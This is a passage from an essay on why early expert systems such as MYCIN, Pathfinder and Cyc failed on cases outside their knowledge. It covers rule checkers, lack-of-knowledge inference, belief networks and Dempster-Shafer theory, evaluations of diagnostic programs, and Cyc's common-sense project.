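But the table included only conditions that existing rules already used. Suppose that the right dose also depends on whether the patient's kidneys are working normally, but none of the rules for that dose includes this condition. A complete table would need 16 rows, but the checker would build one with eight and report no gaps once an expert had added the two missing rules. *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, the original article about the checker, describes its purpose as verifying that a set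 of rules "comprehensively spans the knowledge of a specialized domain". However, the checker could verify only that the rules covered every combination of the conditions that the rule writers had thought to include.

### The reasons missing from the rules

Even a rule that is correct for nearly every patient can fail for an unusual one. William Clancey studied this problem while building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students.

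Clancey (1983), in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, explains the rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently blackens the teeth, which is socially undesirable.

Suppose a seven-year-old has an infection that may be fatal, and tetracycline is the only suitable drug available. A doctor who knows the rule is there to prevent stained teeth can see that stained teeth are better than death, and may decide to break the rule. MYCIN could not make this comparison because it had no record of the reason for the rule, so it could not distinguish a rule that prevents stained teeth from one that prevents a fatal reaction.

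The missing reason also matters for patients close to the age limit. Children's teeth develop gradually, and the cutoff at age eight stands in for that process. The builders admit in *Additional Knowledge Structures* that without the underlying explanation, it is difficult to know how far the rule's condition "can be stretched safely".

They had deliberately left out intermediate steps B, C and D when a rule could go straight from A to E and still give the right treatment. Specialists reasoned in a similar way. Clancey found that doctors often struggled to justify rules they believed and followed, because the intermediate steps were usually the same for every patient and they had no need to think about them. The shortcut worked for ordinary patients, but when one of the missing steps did not hold, MYCIN could not check it because the step was not in its rules.

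Clancey's other example is an outbreak of meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area caused by *Coccidioides*, a fungus. People normally caught it by travelling to the San Joaquin Valley, but these patients had not been there. Newspapers reported that unusual winds had carried the organism to them. A rule that checked for travel to the valley would have missed these cases. An expert could make sense of them because the disease worked in the usual way and only the route of exposure had changed.

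Causal knowledge could therefore help a system recognise when a rule should not apply and provide what Clancey calls "feedback that everything fits". For example, if a program concluded that bacteria had reached the brain from the lungs, it could check whether anything about the patient made that route plausible. If it found no plausible route for any organism on its list, that would be some evidence that the answer was not on the list.

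There are good objections to relying on this. Doctors cannot directly observe most steps in a disease, so they have to assume them, and a program that made the same assumptions might produce a plausible story for almost any diagnosis. There is also no obvious place to stop adding detail, since a full explanation of the tetracycline rule ends in chemistry. Causal models have gaps too. A program could not explain the Bay Area cases without the fact that wind can carry a fungus to another region. The Cyc project later tried to write down this kind of general knowledge on a large scale.

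I think Clancey's argument is still the most promising in this section, because it gives a program something to check besides the wording of its rules. But it went largely untested at the time. When Clancey compared several well-known expert systems, none stored the justifications for its rules.

### When not knowing something is evidence

A system with an incomplete knowledge base also needs a rule for what to conclude when it cannot find a fact. One option is to treat the fact as false. The computer scientist Raymond Reiter described this inference rule for databases in 1978 and called it the closed-world assumption. It works well for an airline's timetable, because the airline lists all its flights. If the timetable shows no flight from Leeds to Lima, the airline has no such flight.

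MYCIN treated its list of organisms this way, but not the facts about a patient, which could stay unknown.

People use a more cautious version of this inference. Someone who has lived in a town for thirty years can be almost certain that it has no airport, even if nobody has told them so, because they would have heard about one. Davis takes this "if it were true I would know" reasoning from a 1973 paper by Jaime Carbonell and Allan Collins. Collins and the psychologist Dedre Gentner later studied it in people, calling it lack-of-knowledge inference. As Davis restates it, if you know a great deal about a subject, and you don't know that a claim about an important aspect of it is true, the claim is probably false.

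A little probability shows why the conditions matter. Let p be the probability that a fact is true before you search your memory, and let k be the probability that you would know it if it were true. Assuming that you never "know" something false, the probability that it is true even though you do not know it is

p(1 - k) / (1 - pk)

Suppose p is 0.5. If you would almost certainly have heard of the fact if it were true (k = 0.95), not having heard of it lowers its probability to about 5%. If you would probably not have heard of it (k = 0.2), the probability falls only to 44%, so your ignorance is weak evidence that it is false. The closed-world assumption is the extreme case in which k is 1 and the probability falls to zero.

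The inference can fail even for an expert. In early 1976, a pneumonia specialist might have reasoned that the disease had no other important bacterial cause, because specialists would know about it. This reasoning meets both of Davis's conditions, but the conclusion was wrong. Doctors had treated patients infected with *Legionella* without ever identifying the bacterium, and k was low for this fact even among specialists, because *Legionella* does not grow in the cultures that laboratories normally used. The inference therefore also requires that the fact would have reached you through the sources you rely on.

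To use this inference, MYCIN would have needed at least a rough value of k for each topic. Davis recognised this obstacle. A program could reason from its lack of knowledge only if it had some measure of how complete its knowledge was, and the number of rules on a topic did not provide one. The builders of INTERNIST-1 had estimated their program's coverage, but only as an average across internal medicine, and the estimate came from people who knew which diseases they had not yet added.

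A good estimate of k would also have helped a system decide when to abstain. When the system finds no support for a diagnosis, it can reasonably rule the diagnosis out if k is high, but should answer that it does not know if k is low. Language models may have internal signals of familiarity that can help with this, but MYCIN had only what its builders wrote down, which did not include how much they had left out.

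## Did replacing certainty factors with probability solve the problem?

During the 1980s several researchers, some of them at Stanford, tried to improve how expert systems combined evidence by replacing certainty factors with probability. The change removed much of the double counting and gave the numbers a definite meaning. But a probability calculation divides belief among the answers on a list, so it can still assign a high probability to a wrong answer when the right one is not on the list.

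### What belief networks repaired

A belief network is a graph of uncertain variables, with an arrow wherever one variable directly affects the probability of another. The builder draws the graph, then gives each variable a table of probabilities with one row for each combination of values of the variables pointing to it.

The Chernobyl example shows what this achieves. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that thousands have died. A journalist phones a witness, who will report thousands of deaths with probability 80% if they happened and 20% if they did not. A television channel and a newspaper both repeat the interview, and neither would have run the story without it. In the network, one arrow runs from the deaths to the interview, and another runs from the interview to each report.

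When you see the television report, the probability rises from 10% to 31%. When you then read the newspaper, it stays at 31%, because you already knew what the witness had said. A program that treated the reports as independent would count the witness twice and reach 64%.

Belief networks also handle competing causes. In *The Certainty-Factor Model*, Heckerman supplies probabilities for Mr. Holmes and his burglar alarm, starting with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a burglary. When two neighbours phone about the alarm, the probability rises to about 16 in 10,000, though one of them is a practical joker whose call is weak evidence. When the radio then reports an earthquake, it falls to about 6 in 10,000. Without the phone calls, the earthquake report would have left it at 1 in 10,000. Nobody has to write a rule linking earthquakes to burglaries, because the effect follows from the arrows that run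 from each of them to the alarm.

Experts also found the probabilities easier to supply. MYCIN's rules ran from evidence to conclusion, but doctors generally prefer to estimate how often a disease causes a symptom. That figure also varies less between groups of patients, because the probability of a disease given a symptom depends on how common the disease is in each group, and how common other diseases that cause the symptom are.

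### Separating ignorance from balanced evidence

Ordinary probability has trouble representing a lack of information. A doctor who has no idea which of four diseases a patient has might give each a 25% probability. A doctor with good statistics showing that the four are equally common would do the same.

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in the 1960s and 1970s that distinguishes these situations. It allows evidence to support a set of answers without dividing the support among them. *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe's chapter in the MYCIN retrospective, uses the example of a patient with jaundice who might have hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones or pancreatic cancer. Before there is any evidence, the theory assigns all the belief, a total of 1, to the set of four diseases.

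If a finding then supports a cause inside the liver to the degree 0.6, without favouring either hepatitis or cirrhosis, the pair receives 0.6. In ordinary probability, the other 0.4 would have to go to gallstones and cancer. Here it stays with the full set of four, because the finding was not evidence for those two diseases. Each possibility therefore has a range of belief. The range for the pair is 0.6 to 1, and the range for hepatitis alone is 0 to 1, since nothing yet supports it specifically or counts against it.

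The theory also fixes a fault in certainty factors, which gave 0 both for no evidence and for evidence that cancelled out. If one finding supports a diagnosis to degree 0.5 and another opposes it equally, Dempster's rule for combining evidence leaves a third of the belief for the diagnosis, a third against it and a third uncommitted. With no evidence, all the belief is uncommitted.

Gordon and Shortliffe thought MYCIN was well suited to Dempster-Shafer theory but had not implemented it when they wrote their chapter. Their work was the most recent in the retrospective, and the team had retired MYCIN's medical knowledge several years earlier. Computation was also an obstacle. Each of MYCIN's existing rules supported or opposed a single organism, which kept the calculation manageable, but the theory would have been most useful for evidence about groups, such as a finding that suggests the Enterobacteriaceae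 but no particular member of the family. Reorganising the knowledge base around such groups would have made the computation grow exponentially, because a list of n organisms has 2ⁿ subsets. For MYCIN's 120 organisms, that is more than 10³⁶.

Even if the team had overcome this, the theory would still have required a complete list of diseases. The uncommitted 0.4 represents ignorance about which of the four diseases the patient has. Gordon and Shortliffe mention that jaundice of this kind has other causes, which they left out to keep the example simple. The calculation could not have accounted for a patient with one of those.

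Dempster's rule can hide a sign of this. When two findings support sets with no disease in common, the rule discards the conflicting share of belief and scales up the rest. In a later step of the jaundice example, the discarded share is 0.56, yet hepatitis still ends up with a belief of 0.545. A conflict this large might mean that an observation was wrong, or that the patient had a fifth disease that could produce all the findings. A doctor who saw only the final figures would not know about the conflict.

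### Testing the methods in Pathfinder

Researchers at Stanford and the University of Southern California compared these approaches in Pathfinder, a program they began in 1983 to help pathologists diagnose lymph node diseases. A pathologist examined a tissue sample under a microscope and entered its features, and the program calculated a probability for each disease.

Pathfinder's first inference method was loosely based on Dempster-Shafer theory. The team later switched to Bayes' rule without telling their expert, the pathologist Bharat Nathwani, who was testing the program. After a few cases he exclaimed, "What did you do to the program? This is fantastic!"

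Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, followed this up with a formal test. A pathology resident recorded the features in 26 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. Three methods then calculated a belief in each disease from the same expert estimates:

- Simple Bayes assumed that the features were independent of each other within each disease.
- The odds-likelihood method also assumed independence among patients without the disease. This made it a close relative of MYCIN's combining function.
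- "Naive Dempster-Shafer" was the team's original method.

Nathwani rated each set of results from 0 to 10 without knowing which method had produced it. He also gave his own probabilities, from which Heckerman worked out the best diagnosis for the patient. Heckerman measured the harm from a wrong diagnosis in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. On this scale, missing Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, counts as far worse than prescribing unnecessary antibiotics for a virus.

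| Method | Average rating | Cases matching the best diagnosis (of 24) | Average harm from misdiagnosis (micromorts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster-Shafer | 0.03 | 12 | 10,587 |

The averages for ratings and harm give more weight to common diseases. Nathwani preferred simple Bayes to the method resembling MYCIN's, but the two were equally good for patients. The third method, based on Dempster-Shafer theory, was much worse, adding roughly a 1% risk of death. Heckerman describes this method as the work of novices and points out that it left a disease's score unchanged when a finding ruled the disease out, so the result is not evidence against the theory itself.

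The odds-likelihood method tended to blur the differences between diseases. Suppose three diseases are equally common, and each of a series of findings occurs in 80% of patients with the first, 60% with the second and 20% with the third. As these findings accumulate in a patient, the probability of the first disease approaches 100% under simple Bayes. Under the odds-likelihood method, the probabilities of the first two diseases approach 50% each, because each finding is more common in the second disease than in the average of the other two. The blurring sometimes helped. Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood results in five cases, apparently because simple Bayes had counted related features twice and produced overconfident results.

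A belief network could deal with those related features directly. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions of the program on 53 referred cases, one that assumed independence and one that used a belief network. With the belief network, the average rating rose from 7.99 to 8.94, and the number of cases matching the best diagnosis rose from 47 to 50. The average harm from misdiagnosis fell from 340 micromorts to 16, although chance could more easily explain this difference than the one in ratings.

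The network took about 40 more hours to build. It contained 74,854 probabilities, against 16,620 in the simpler version, but the team could calculate most of them from others, so Nathwani had to supply only 13,736. Some of the improvement came from asking him better questions. He could estimate a cell's colour more easily once he had specified its type, and this contributed to more of the improved cases than avoiding double counting did.

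These results are good evidence that a belief network can reproduce an expert's judgement in a complicated field. They are weaker evidence of accuracy, because Nathwani supplied the program's knowledge, rated its output and set the standard for the best diagnosis. That standard was his opinion of the recorded features, not the patient's confirmed disease. This was done for practical reasons, because a less experienced pathologist often missed or misread features, and those errors would have hidden any difference between the two versions.

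Both versions assumed that the list of diseases was complete. This was more reasonable for Pathfinder than for most programs, because its list of over 60 diseases covered nearly everything that occurs in a lymph node, and a pathologist normally knows which organ a sample came from. The researchers excluded cases that did not involve lymph-node tissue, so the study did not test what the program would do with them.

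### When every disease scores zero

Heckerman removed two of the 26 cases from the 1988 comparison and scored the other 24. In the two removed cases, simple Bayes and the odds-likelihood method both gave every disease a probability of zero, and Nathwani found the lists of features confusing.

A zero for every disease clearly shows that the program's knowledge does not fit the case, but not why. The patient might have an unlisted disease, the resident might have misread a feature, or the expert might have wrongly said that a feature never occurs in a disease. Nathwani made this last mistake when he said that a certain cluster of cells never appeared in most of the diseases. He later saw small numbers of them in unexpected places. A teaching slide, *Studies of Pathfinder Diagnostic Performance*, reports that incorrect zeros caused misdiagnoses in 10% of cases.

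One remedy is to replace the zeros with very small probabilities, so that a single surprising feature can't rule out the correct disease. But this also removes the warning, because some disease will now score higher than the rest, however badly they all fit.

Suppose a program lists three equally common diseases. The patient's findings have a probability of 0.002 under the first and 0.0001 under each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the first disease is 0.002 divided by the sum of the three figures, 0.0022, or about 91%. It is this high even though the findings would be very unlikely in a patient with that disease, because they would be 20 times less likely under either alternative.

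The calculation is correct if the patient must have one of the three diseases. The 91% therefore means "91% if the list is complete", and a doctor who sees only the number may not realise this.

### Adding an "other" disease

An obvious repair is to add a fourth entry, "other", for everything not on the list. Suppose 1% of patients have an unlisted disease and the three listed diseases account for 33% each. Among patients with an unlisted disease, the findings have a probability of 0.05.

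| Disease | Starting probability | Probability of the findings | Product | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | 0.002 | 0.00066 | 54% |
| Second | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.000033 | 3% |
| Third | 0.33 | 0.0001 | 0.000033 | 3% |
| Other | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 41% |

The probability of the first disease falls from 91% to about 54%, and the probability that the patient has something the program does not cover is now 41%. A doctor would probably order more tests.

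But somebody has to guess the two figures for "other". If the probability of the findings under "other" is 0.005 instead of 0.05, the probability of the first disease goes back up to 85%. If it is 0.5, the probability of the first disease drops to 12%. A hospital could estimate the starting probability of "other" by counting past patients whose final diagnosis was not on the list. It is much harder to estimate how likely a particular set of findings is among patients with diseases that nobody has described to the program. A single fixed figure would not work either. The probability of the findings under each listed disease shrinks as the doctor enters more of them, so with enough findings "other" would always come out as the most probable diagnosis.

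Some medical networks include a limited version of this idea. *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993) tested a network built from the knowledge base of QMR, the successor to INTERNIST-1, with about 600 diseases. Each finding had a "leak probability", the chance that it would appear even if the patient had none of the listed diseases. This works well for a single unrelated symptom, but it treats each unexplained finding as a separate coincidence. Suppose an unlisted disease causes five findings, each with a leak probability of 1%. The network calculates the chance of all five appearing without a listed disease as one in ten billion. A listed disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and causes each finding only a fifth of the time, would be a few hundred times more probable as the explanation.

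Their test also shows that the network can rank the correct disease low even when that disease is on its list. They used 20 difficult published cases with diagnoses established at autopsy. The network agreed with those diagnoses better than two simpler models did, one of which was mathematically equivalent to combining certainty factors. In the first case, that model gave 43 of the 50 leading diseases a probability above 50%, compared with five for the network. But in three of the 20 cases, the network ranked the correct disease 74th, 116th and 212th.

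### Checking whether the findings are surprising

A program can also look for signs of an unlisted disease without having a description of it. When the program applies Bayes' rule, it already calculates the total probability of the findings across all the listed diseases. In the original example, this is a third of 0.0022, or about 0.0007. The program then divides by this total to make the final probabilities add up to 100%. As a result, the total does not appear in the answer, but the program could report it separately.

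The total probability of a patient's findings means little by itself, because any detailed description of a patient is improbable. If a doctor records 20 yes-or-no findings, each equally likely to go either way and independent of the others, every patient's findings have a total probability of about one in a million. The program needs to compare a new patient's total with the totals of earlier patients who had similar tests and whose diseases were on its list. If only 2 in 1,000 of those patients had a total as low as the new patient's, the program should attach a warning to the 91%.

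This is more practical than guessing figures for "other", since the comparison uses only patients the program was built for. It would have detected the two all-zero cases in Pathfinder, but it would raise false alarms for patients with rare listed diseases or mistyped findings. It would also miss an unlisted disease that looks like a common one, which is when a doctor most needs the warning.

### From Leeds to other hospitals

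The check also depends on the earlier patients resembling the new ones. A program for diagnosing abdominal pain, developed by Tim de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds, shows how much can change when a program is used somewhere new. It used Bayes' rule to compare a new patient with records of past patients, so its probabilities came from data instead of an expert's estimates.

According to Hasman, the first major trial tested the program against doctors on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The team's 1972 report in the *British Medical Journal* gave the program's accuracy as 91.8%, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient.

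*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports a later test of the system in eight centres around England, with over 250 doctors and 16,737 patients. By then the system used records of 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Its leading diagnosis was correct in about 68% of the 5,739 cases where doctors had used it and the final diagnosis was known.

Unfamiliar patients were not the only reason for the drop. The doctors entering the findings were also more junior than those in the original study, and they could skip the program when they thought the diagnosis was obvious. Including those easier cases raised its accuracy to just over 70%. Still, a doctor who had relied on the Leeds figure would have expected far fewer errors.

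The accuracy of the first doctor to see the patient rose from 45.6% before the trial to 65.3% during it, and the share of inflamed appendices that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. But much of this improvement did not depend on the program's probabilities. In the centres that tested the parts separately, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% when doctors only filled in a structured form, and to 64.8% when they also used the computer. Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, concluded that the program lacked "common sense" and was less accurate than clinicians, and that future work should concentrate on the forms and on giving doctors feedback.

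Adams and colleagues counted it as an error when a doctor gave no initial diagnosis. The share of patients with no initial diagnosis fell from 14% to 2%, which contributed to the higher accuracy. Firm but wrong diagnoses also became less common, so the doctors were not simply guessing more. But they got no credit in the scoring for recognising that they could not yet tell what was wrong.

The system did have a category somewhat like "other". Doctors used "non-specific abdominal pain" for patients in whom they found no specific cause, and at three of the largest sites almost two-thirds of patients received this diagnosis. With so many past cases, nobody had to guess the category's probabilities. But those figures described the usual patient with unexplained pain, and a patient with a rare, dangerous disease missing from the records might look quite different.

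Hospitals did not always keep the system, despite good results elsewhere. Clyma and Lancaster (1993) report in *Computer aided diagnosis of abdominal pain* that seven health districts in north-west England introduced it in 1987, but only two still used it routinely after 12 months.

### Why unfamiliar inputs can look normal

Modern programs that learn from examples can use a more elaborate version of the check on surprising findings. They estimate how probable an input is, given the training data, and reject it if the probability is too low. This is one way to do novelty rejection, which Hendrickx and colleagues describe.

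A program that rejects only improbable inputs can fail badly. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) trained several kinds of model on small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher probabilities to the house numbers than to photographs of the kind they had learned from, so such a program would have accepted the house numbers.

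A biased coin shows how this is possible. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as probable as any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that you will almost certainly see one of them. If you saw 100 heads, you would have good reason to suspect that someone had switched the coin.

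A better check is therefore to compare an input's probability with those typical of the training data, and to flag it if it is unusually high or low. This would catch the 100 heads. It would still miss a patient whose unlisted disease produces an ordinary set of findings, because nothing the doctor has entered shows the difference.

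## Would enough common-sense knowledge have removed the brittleness?

A doctor can often tell that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one, because doctors know a great deal about people and the world that no medical program of the 1970s contained. McCarthy thought expert systems were brittle because they lacked this knowledge. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write it all down, which became the longest and most expensive test of McCarthy's idea.

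### What McCarthy found missing

McCarthy began by noting that MYCIN could have information about things such as bacteria, symptoms, tests and antibiotics, but not about doctors, hospitals, illness or death. In *Common Sense Knowledge*, part of the same 1984 lecture, he then listed six kinds of everyday knowledge and asked what each would have added to a medical program.

McCarthy put knowledge of how events change a situation first. MYCIN did not predict the effects of treatment, so nobody could ask it when the patient might go home or what harm penicillin might do. The cholera case also involved simultaneous processes, and he called representing those a major unsolved problem. His list also includes the positions and shapes of objects, and everyday physics. Everyone knows that water from a dropped glass will not splash ten feet, though hardly anyone could calculate it. A program that deals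 with people needs some knowledge of what they believe and want, since a patient may refuse a bad-tasting medicine unless someone explains why it is necessary.

The remaining item, knowledge about knowledge, is the most relevant to deciding when to decline a case. McCarthy imagined a more capable MYCIN inferring that a Dr. Smith must know about cholera because he specializes in tropical medicine. You can know that tropical medicine exists, and roughly which patients fall under it, without knowing how to treat them.

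McCarthy also wanted programs to draw conclusions they could later withdraw. In *Common Sense Reasoning*, the next part of the lecture, he gives the example of a car owner whom you might ask for a ride, but not after hearing that the car is being repaired. Circumscription, his own formal method for this, lets a program assume that things are normal unless it has reason to think otherwise. The program can conclude that birds fly, and someone can add penguins and ostriches as exceptions without changing the original statement.

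Common-sense knowledge would have made a program like MYCIN easier to extend, but it would have done less to help the program recognise its limits. For example, a program with the rule that birds fly will conclude that ostriches fly, exactly as it does for sparrows, until somebody adds the exception.

### Falling back on general knowledge

Lenat had earlier written programs that discovered mathematical concepts. They eventually stopped making progress, and he blamed the small amount of knowledge they had started with. *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (Wolfram, 2023) describes Lenat's remedy, which was to encode knowledge about the world as statements of logic and have a program piece them together.

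In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quoted McCarthy's definition of brittleness and set out a ten-year plan. They would first encode about 400 very different articles from a one-volume encyclopedia by hand. A team of 10 to 50 people would then add the other 30,000 or so, mostly by copying and editing existing entries.

Cyc's builders were more interested in what the articles left out than in what they stated. One of the first articles they tried was about coke, the fuel made by heating coal without air and used to extract metal from ore. The article does not explain why people do this. Its readers already know that people run industrial processes because the products are worth more than the ingredients, so the builders had to add that fact to Cyc too.

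Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, gave the fullest argument that enough common-sense knowledge would cure brittleness. Edward Feigenbaum had helped to build DENDRAL, and both men still believed that an expert's skill depends mostly on specific knowledge. They described expert systems as operating on a high plateau until they reach the edge of their knowledge, where they "fall off precipitously". People fall too, they argued, but more general knowledge cushions the fall.

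Their example is an engineer repairing an unfamiliar circuit. The engineer can use general electronics, experience of the same manufacturer's other products, or what everyone knows about machines, such as turning them off and on or hitting them. An analogy with water pipes might suggest looking for a leak or a break. Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis is that intelligent behaviour in unexpected situations often requires falling back on increasingly general knowledge or drawing analogies with specific knowledge from distant fields. Lenat and colleagues also proposed an analogy between medicine and war. If Cyc had a rule about using infiltrators to undermine an enemy, it could suggest creating a medical counterpart to infiltrators.

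To illustrate the brittleness of a system without common-sense knowledge, Lenat and Feigenbaum imagined a skin-disease program that receives a description of a ten-year-old car with reddish spots and diagnoses measles. Falling back on general knowledge would not fix this, because a system falls back only when its specific knowledge fails to apply, and the rule about reddish spots does apply. The program needs to apply the general fact that only living things catch diseases even when its specialised rules seem to be working. MYCIN needed the same kind of check, because its rules could find strong support for a bacterium in a patient who was ill with something else.

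### Working out how a rule could fail

Lenat and colleagues described a check of this kind. Suppose an expert enters the rule that if a doctor asks a patient "Do you have x?" and the answer is yes, then the patient has x. An ordinary expert system would accept this rule, but its terms for doctors, patients and interviews would be mere labels, so the rule might as well have read "if F083(A,B,C) was D, conclude F002(B,C)".

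With Cyc, the expert would instead have to connect each term to Cyc's existing entries. An interview question is a kind of query, which is a kind of communication and involves memory. Under the entry for communication, the listener must understand the message and the speaker must want to send it. Under the entry for memory, the recollection should be accurate. Cyc could produce six ways for the rule to fail by negating each of these conditions in turn. For example, the patient might have misunderstood the question, misremembered the answer, or not wanted to tell the truth. Cyc could also infer that some of these failures are unlikely, since a doctor providing a service has little reason to ask a misleading question.

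This improves on the checker for ONCOCIN, which could only combine conditions that the rule writers had already used. Nobody had to think of lying when writing the interview rule, though somebody had to when writing about communication. If Cyc found no conditions in an entry and could not work any out, it stopped looking, so it treated a process whose conditions were missing as one that could not fail.

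The list also does not show which of the failures, if any, has happened to this patient. Lenat and colleagues acknowledged that a program could keep generating less and less likely exceptions (for example, the patient was deaf, and the doctor took silence for "I don't know"). A doctor who received all of them with every diagnosis would soon stop reading them.

### How much knowledge would be enough?

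Lenat and Feigenbaum thought the job was manageable. They estimated that full breadth would take about a million frames, their term for a structured entry on one concept. One calculation multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each, giving 900,000. Another, from Marvin Minsky, assumed that people store four lasting memories an hour for the 200,000 hours before adulthood, giving about 800,000. They expected a useful system to need between 20% and 50% of the total, and estimated that building a knowledge base of under a million frames would take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade.

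After that, Cyc was supposed to learn by reading, and eventually by doing its own research. They did not believe that a program could learn much from text until people had entered a large stock of knowledge by hand, and they listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the vain hopes of their field.

### Objections to the programme

Some critics thought the plan misunderstood what knowledge is. In *Expert Systems*, Winograd, Davis and colleagues (1985) discussed how far such programs could go, in a conference panel that included Stuart Dreyfus and Brian Cantwell Smith. These critics wrote at greater length elsewhere, as did Stuart's brother Hubert and Winograd's co-author Fernando Flores. Their arguments are easier to judge now that language models have acquired broad knowledge from text.

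The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued in their 1986 book *Mind over Machine* that experts respond to a situation because it resembles many they have met before, rather than by following stored rules as beginners do. When a programmer asks experts for their rules, they go back to ones a beginner might use. On this view, adding more rules to Cyc would never have produced expertise.

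MYCIN's blinded test counts against the strongest form of this argument, since a program made of rules matched specialists on meningitis, at least when everyone worked from a written summary. Language models fit the argument better, because they learn from enormous numbers of examples and nobody writes their rules. But Hubert Dreyfus also thought that common sense depends on having a body and caring about what happens. If so, a system that has only read about food and hunger should lack common sense about them, yet current language models answer ordinary questions about both very well.

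Winograd and Flores, in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986), argued that a program's designers decide in advance which objects, properties and relations it can deal with, and that it cannot deal with anything else. This describes MYCIN exactly. Cyc was more flexible, because its builders could add new kinds of entry whenever they found something they could not express, but a person still had to notice that something was missing.

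The claim is not literally true of language models, because nobody writes a list of concepts for them. A user can describe an invented disease in a few sentences and ask the model to reason about it. A weaker version of the claim still holds, because the builders choose the training text, which includes nothing written after a certain date. A model trained only on text from before 1976 would contain nothing about Legionnaires' disease, and if Winograd and Flores are right, its advice on pneumonia would read as if nothing were missing.

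Smith answered Lenat and Feigenbaum in *The Owl and the Electric Encyclopedia* (1991). He accused them of jumping from a broad intuition about knowledge to a plan for building a knowledge base, without working out what gives its entries meaning. He thought meaning depended on context and use, so a system that took no part in the world would be like a printed encyclopedia, whose entries mean something only because people read them.

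Language models handle the context of words far better than this objection suggests, but the objection is more convincing about the connection between words and a particular patient. Enough general knowledge would have let MYCIN reject amniotic fluid from a man, but it would not have exposed an error consistent with the rest of the record, such as a nurse typing in the age of the patient in the next bed. However much text a language model was trained on, it has the same difficulty if it receives only typed notes.

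### Pratt's visit to Cyc

Vaughan Pratt, a Stanford computer scientist, questioned Cyc in a short session in 1994, near the end of the project's original decade. Cyc then had about half a million rules. Stanford Magazine described Pratt as one of the few independent experts to have questioned the system, and reported his view that its knowledge and reasoning fell short of what had been claimed for them. Hal Finney (2001) summarised Pratt's findings in a mailing-list post, *Re: IP: Birth of a Thinking Machine*.

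| Cyc had the information that | But it lacked the information that |
|---|---|
| Bread is a food | Bread is not a drink |
| Lack of food causes hunger, and people can die of starvation | Hunger and starvation are related |
| Some planets are larger than others, and which ones | How large each planet is |
| The Earth has an atmosphere | The sky is blue |

Pratt had prepared a list of questions but used few of them because they were obviously too hard for the program. *CYC: Building HAL*, another second-hand account, adds that he found the program very impressive as an experiment, though not what he had been led to expect.

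This was one brief session, and Pratt was looking for gaps, so it doesn't show how often Cyc would have failed in ordinary use. But the kind of gap he found matters because the Breadth Hypothesis relies on general facts to fill in for missing specific ones. A single statement that foods are not normally drinks would have covered bread, cheese and thousands of other things, but Cyc did not have it. It seemed to Finney that Cyc had few facts beyond those that people had entered one by one.

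Cyc did much better in a Pentagon exercise in July 1998. The teams behind Cyc and a dozen other systems each received 300 pages of difficult material to enter, then complicated questions about it. According to the company, Cyc scored higher than all the others put together. Finney saw no conflict with Pratt's findings, because Cyc was good at combining facts once it had them. As with MYCIN's meningitis test, the questions covered material that people had already given the program.

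### What became of the project

By 2001 Cyc had 1.4 million assertions, roughly three times as many as when Pratt saw it. Finney doubted that this had made a qualitative difference, and could find no later outside examination of Cyc. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *CYC*, was disappointed by how Cyc's designers had dealt with four old problems, including how to reason with contradictory beliefs.

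MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a commercial use of Cyc, in which a company called Lucid worked with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart), and the system was meant to give its reasons for each patient it selected. But the developers first had to add medical information. Three decades of general knowledge had not removed the need to add knowledge of each new field, though Lenat and Feigenbaum had never claimed it would.

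In *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, Yuxi Liu estimates that building its 30 million rules took $200 million and 2,000 person-years over 40 years. That is four times the money and ten times the labour estimated in 1987. Liu concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity, and that there is no evidence of general intelligence because its company was so secretive.

The secrecy also means that nobody outside the project can say whether the later Cyc failed less abruptly than MYCIN on unfamiliar problems. Cyc's history is stronger evidence against Lenat and Feigenbaum's method than against the Breadth Hypothesis. Language models acquired broad knowledge from training on text, without the hand-built knowledge base that was supposed to come first.

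### Checking a language model against stored facts

In 2023, Lenat and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed combining language models, which were fluent but unreliable, with Cyc, which could give an explicit argument for each conclusion. Cyc would reject false statements from a language model, and language models would propose new facts for Cyc. One of their requirements for a trustworthy system was that it have a realistic model of what it does and does not know.

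A system with incomplete knowledge cannot always reject false statements. If its stored facts neither prove nor contradict a statement, the reason may only be that nobody entered the relevant fact. For example, the version of Cyc that Pratt saw could not have rejected the claim that bread is a drink.

Suppose a language model makes 100 statements, 80 true and 20 false, and a system checks them against stored facts that are correct but can settle only 30% of the true statements and 30% of the false ones. If the system discards only the statements it can disprove, it removes 6 false ones. Of the 94 that remain, 14 are false, so the error rate falls from 20% to about 15%. If it keeps only the statements it can prove, no errors remain, but it keeps only 24 statements and discards 76, of which 56 are true.

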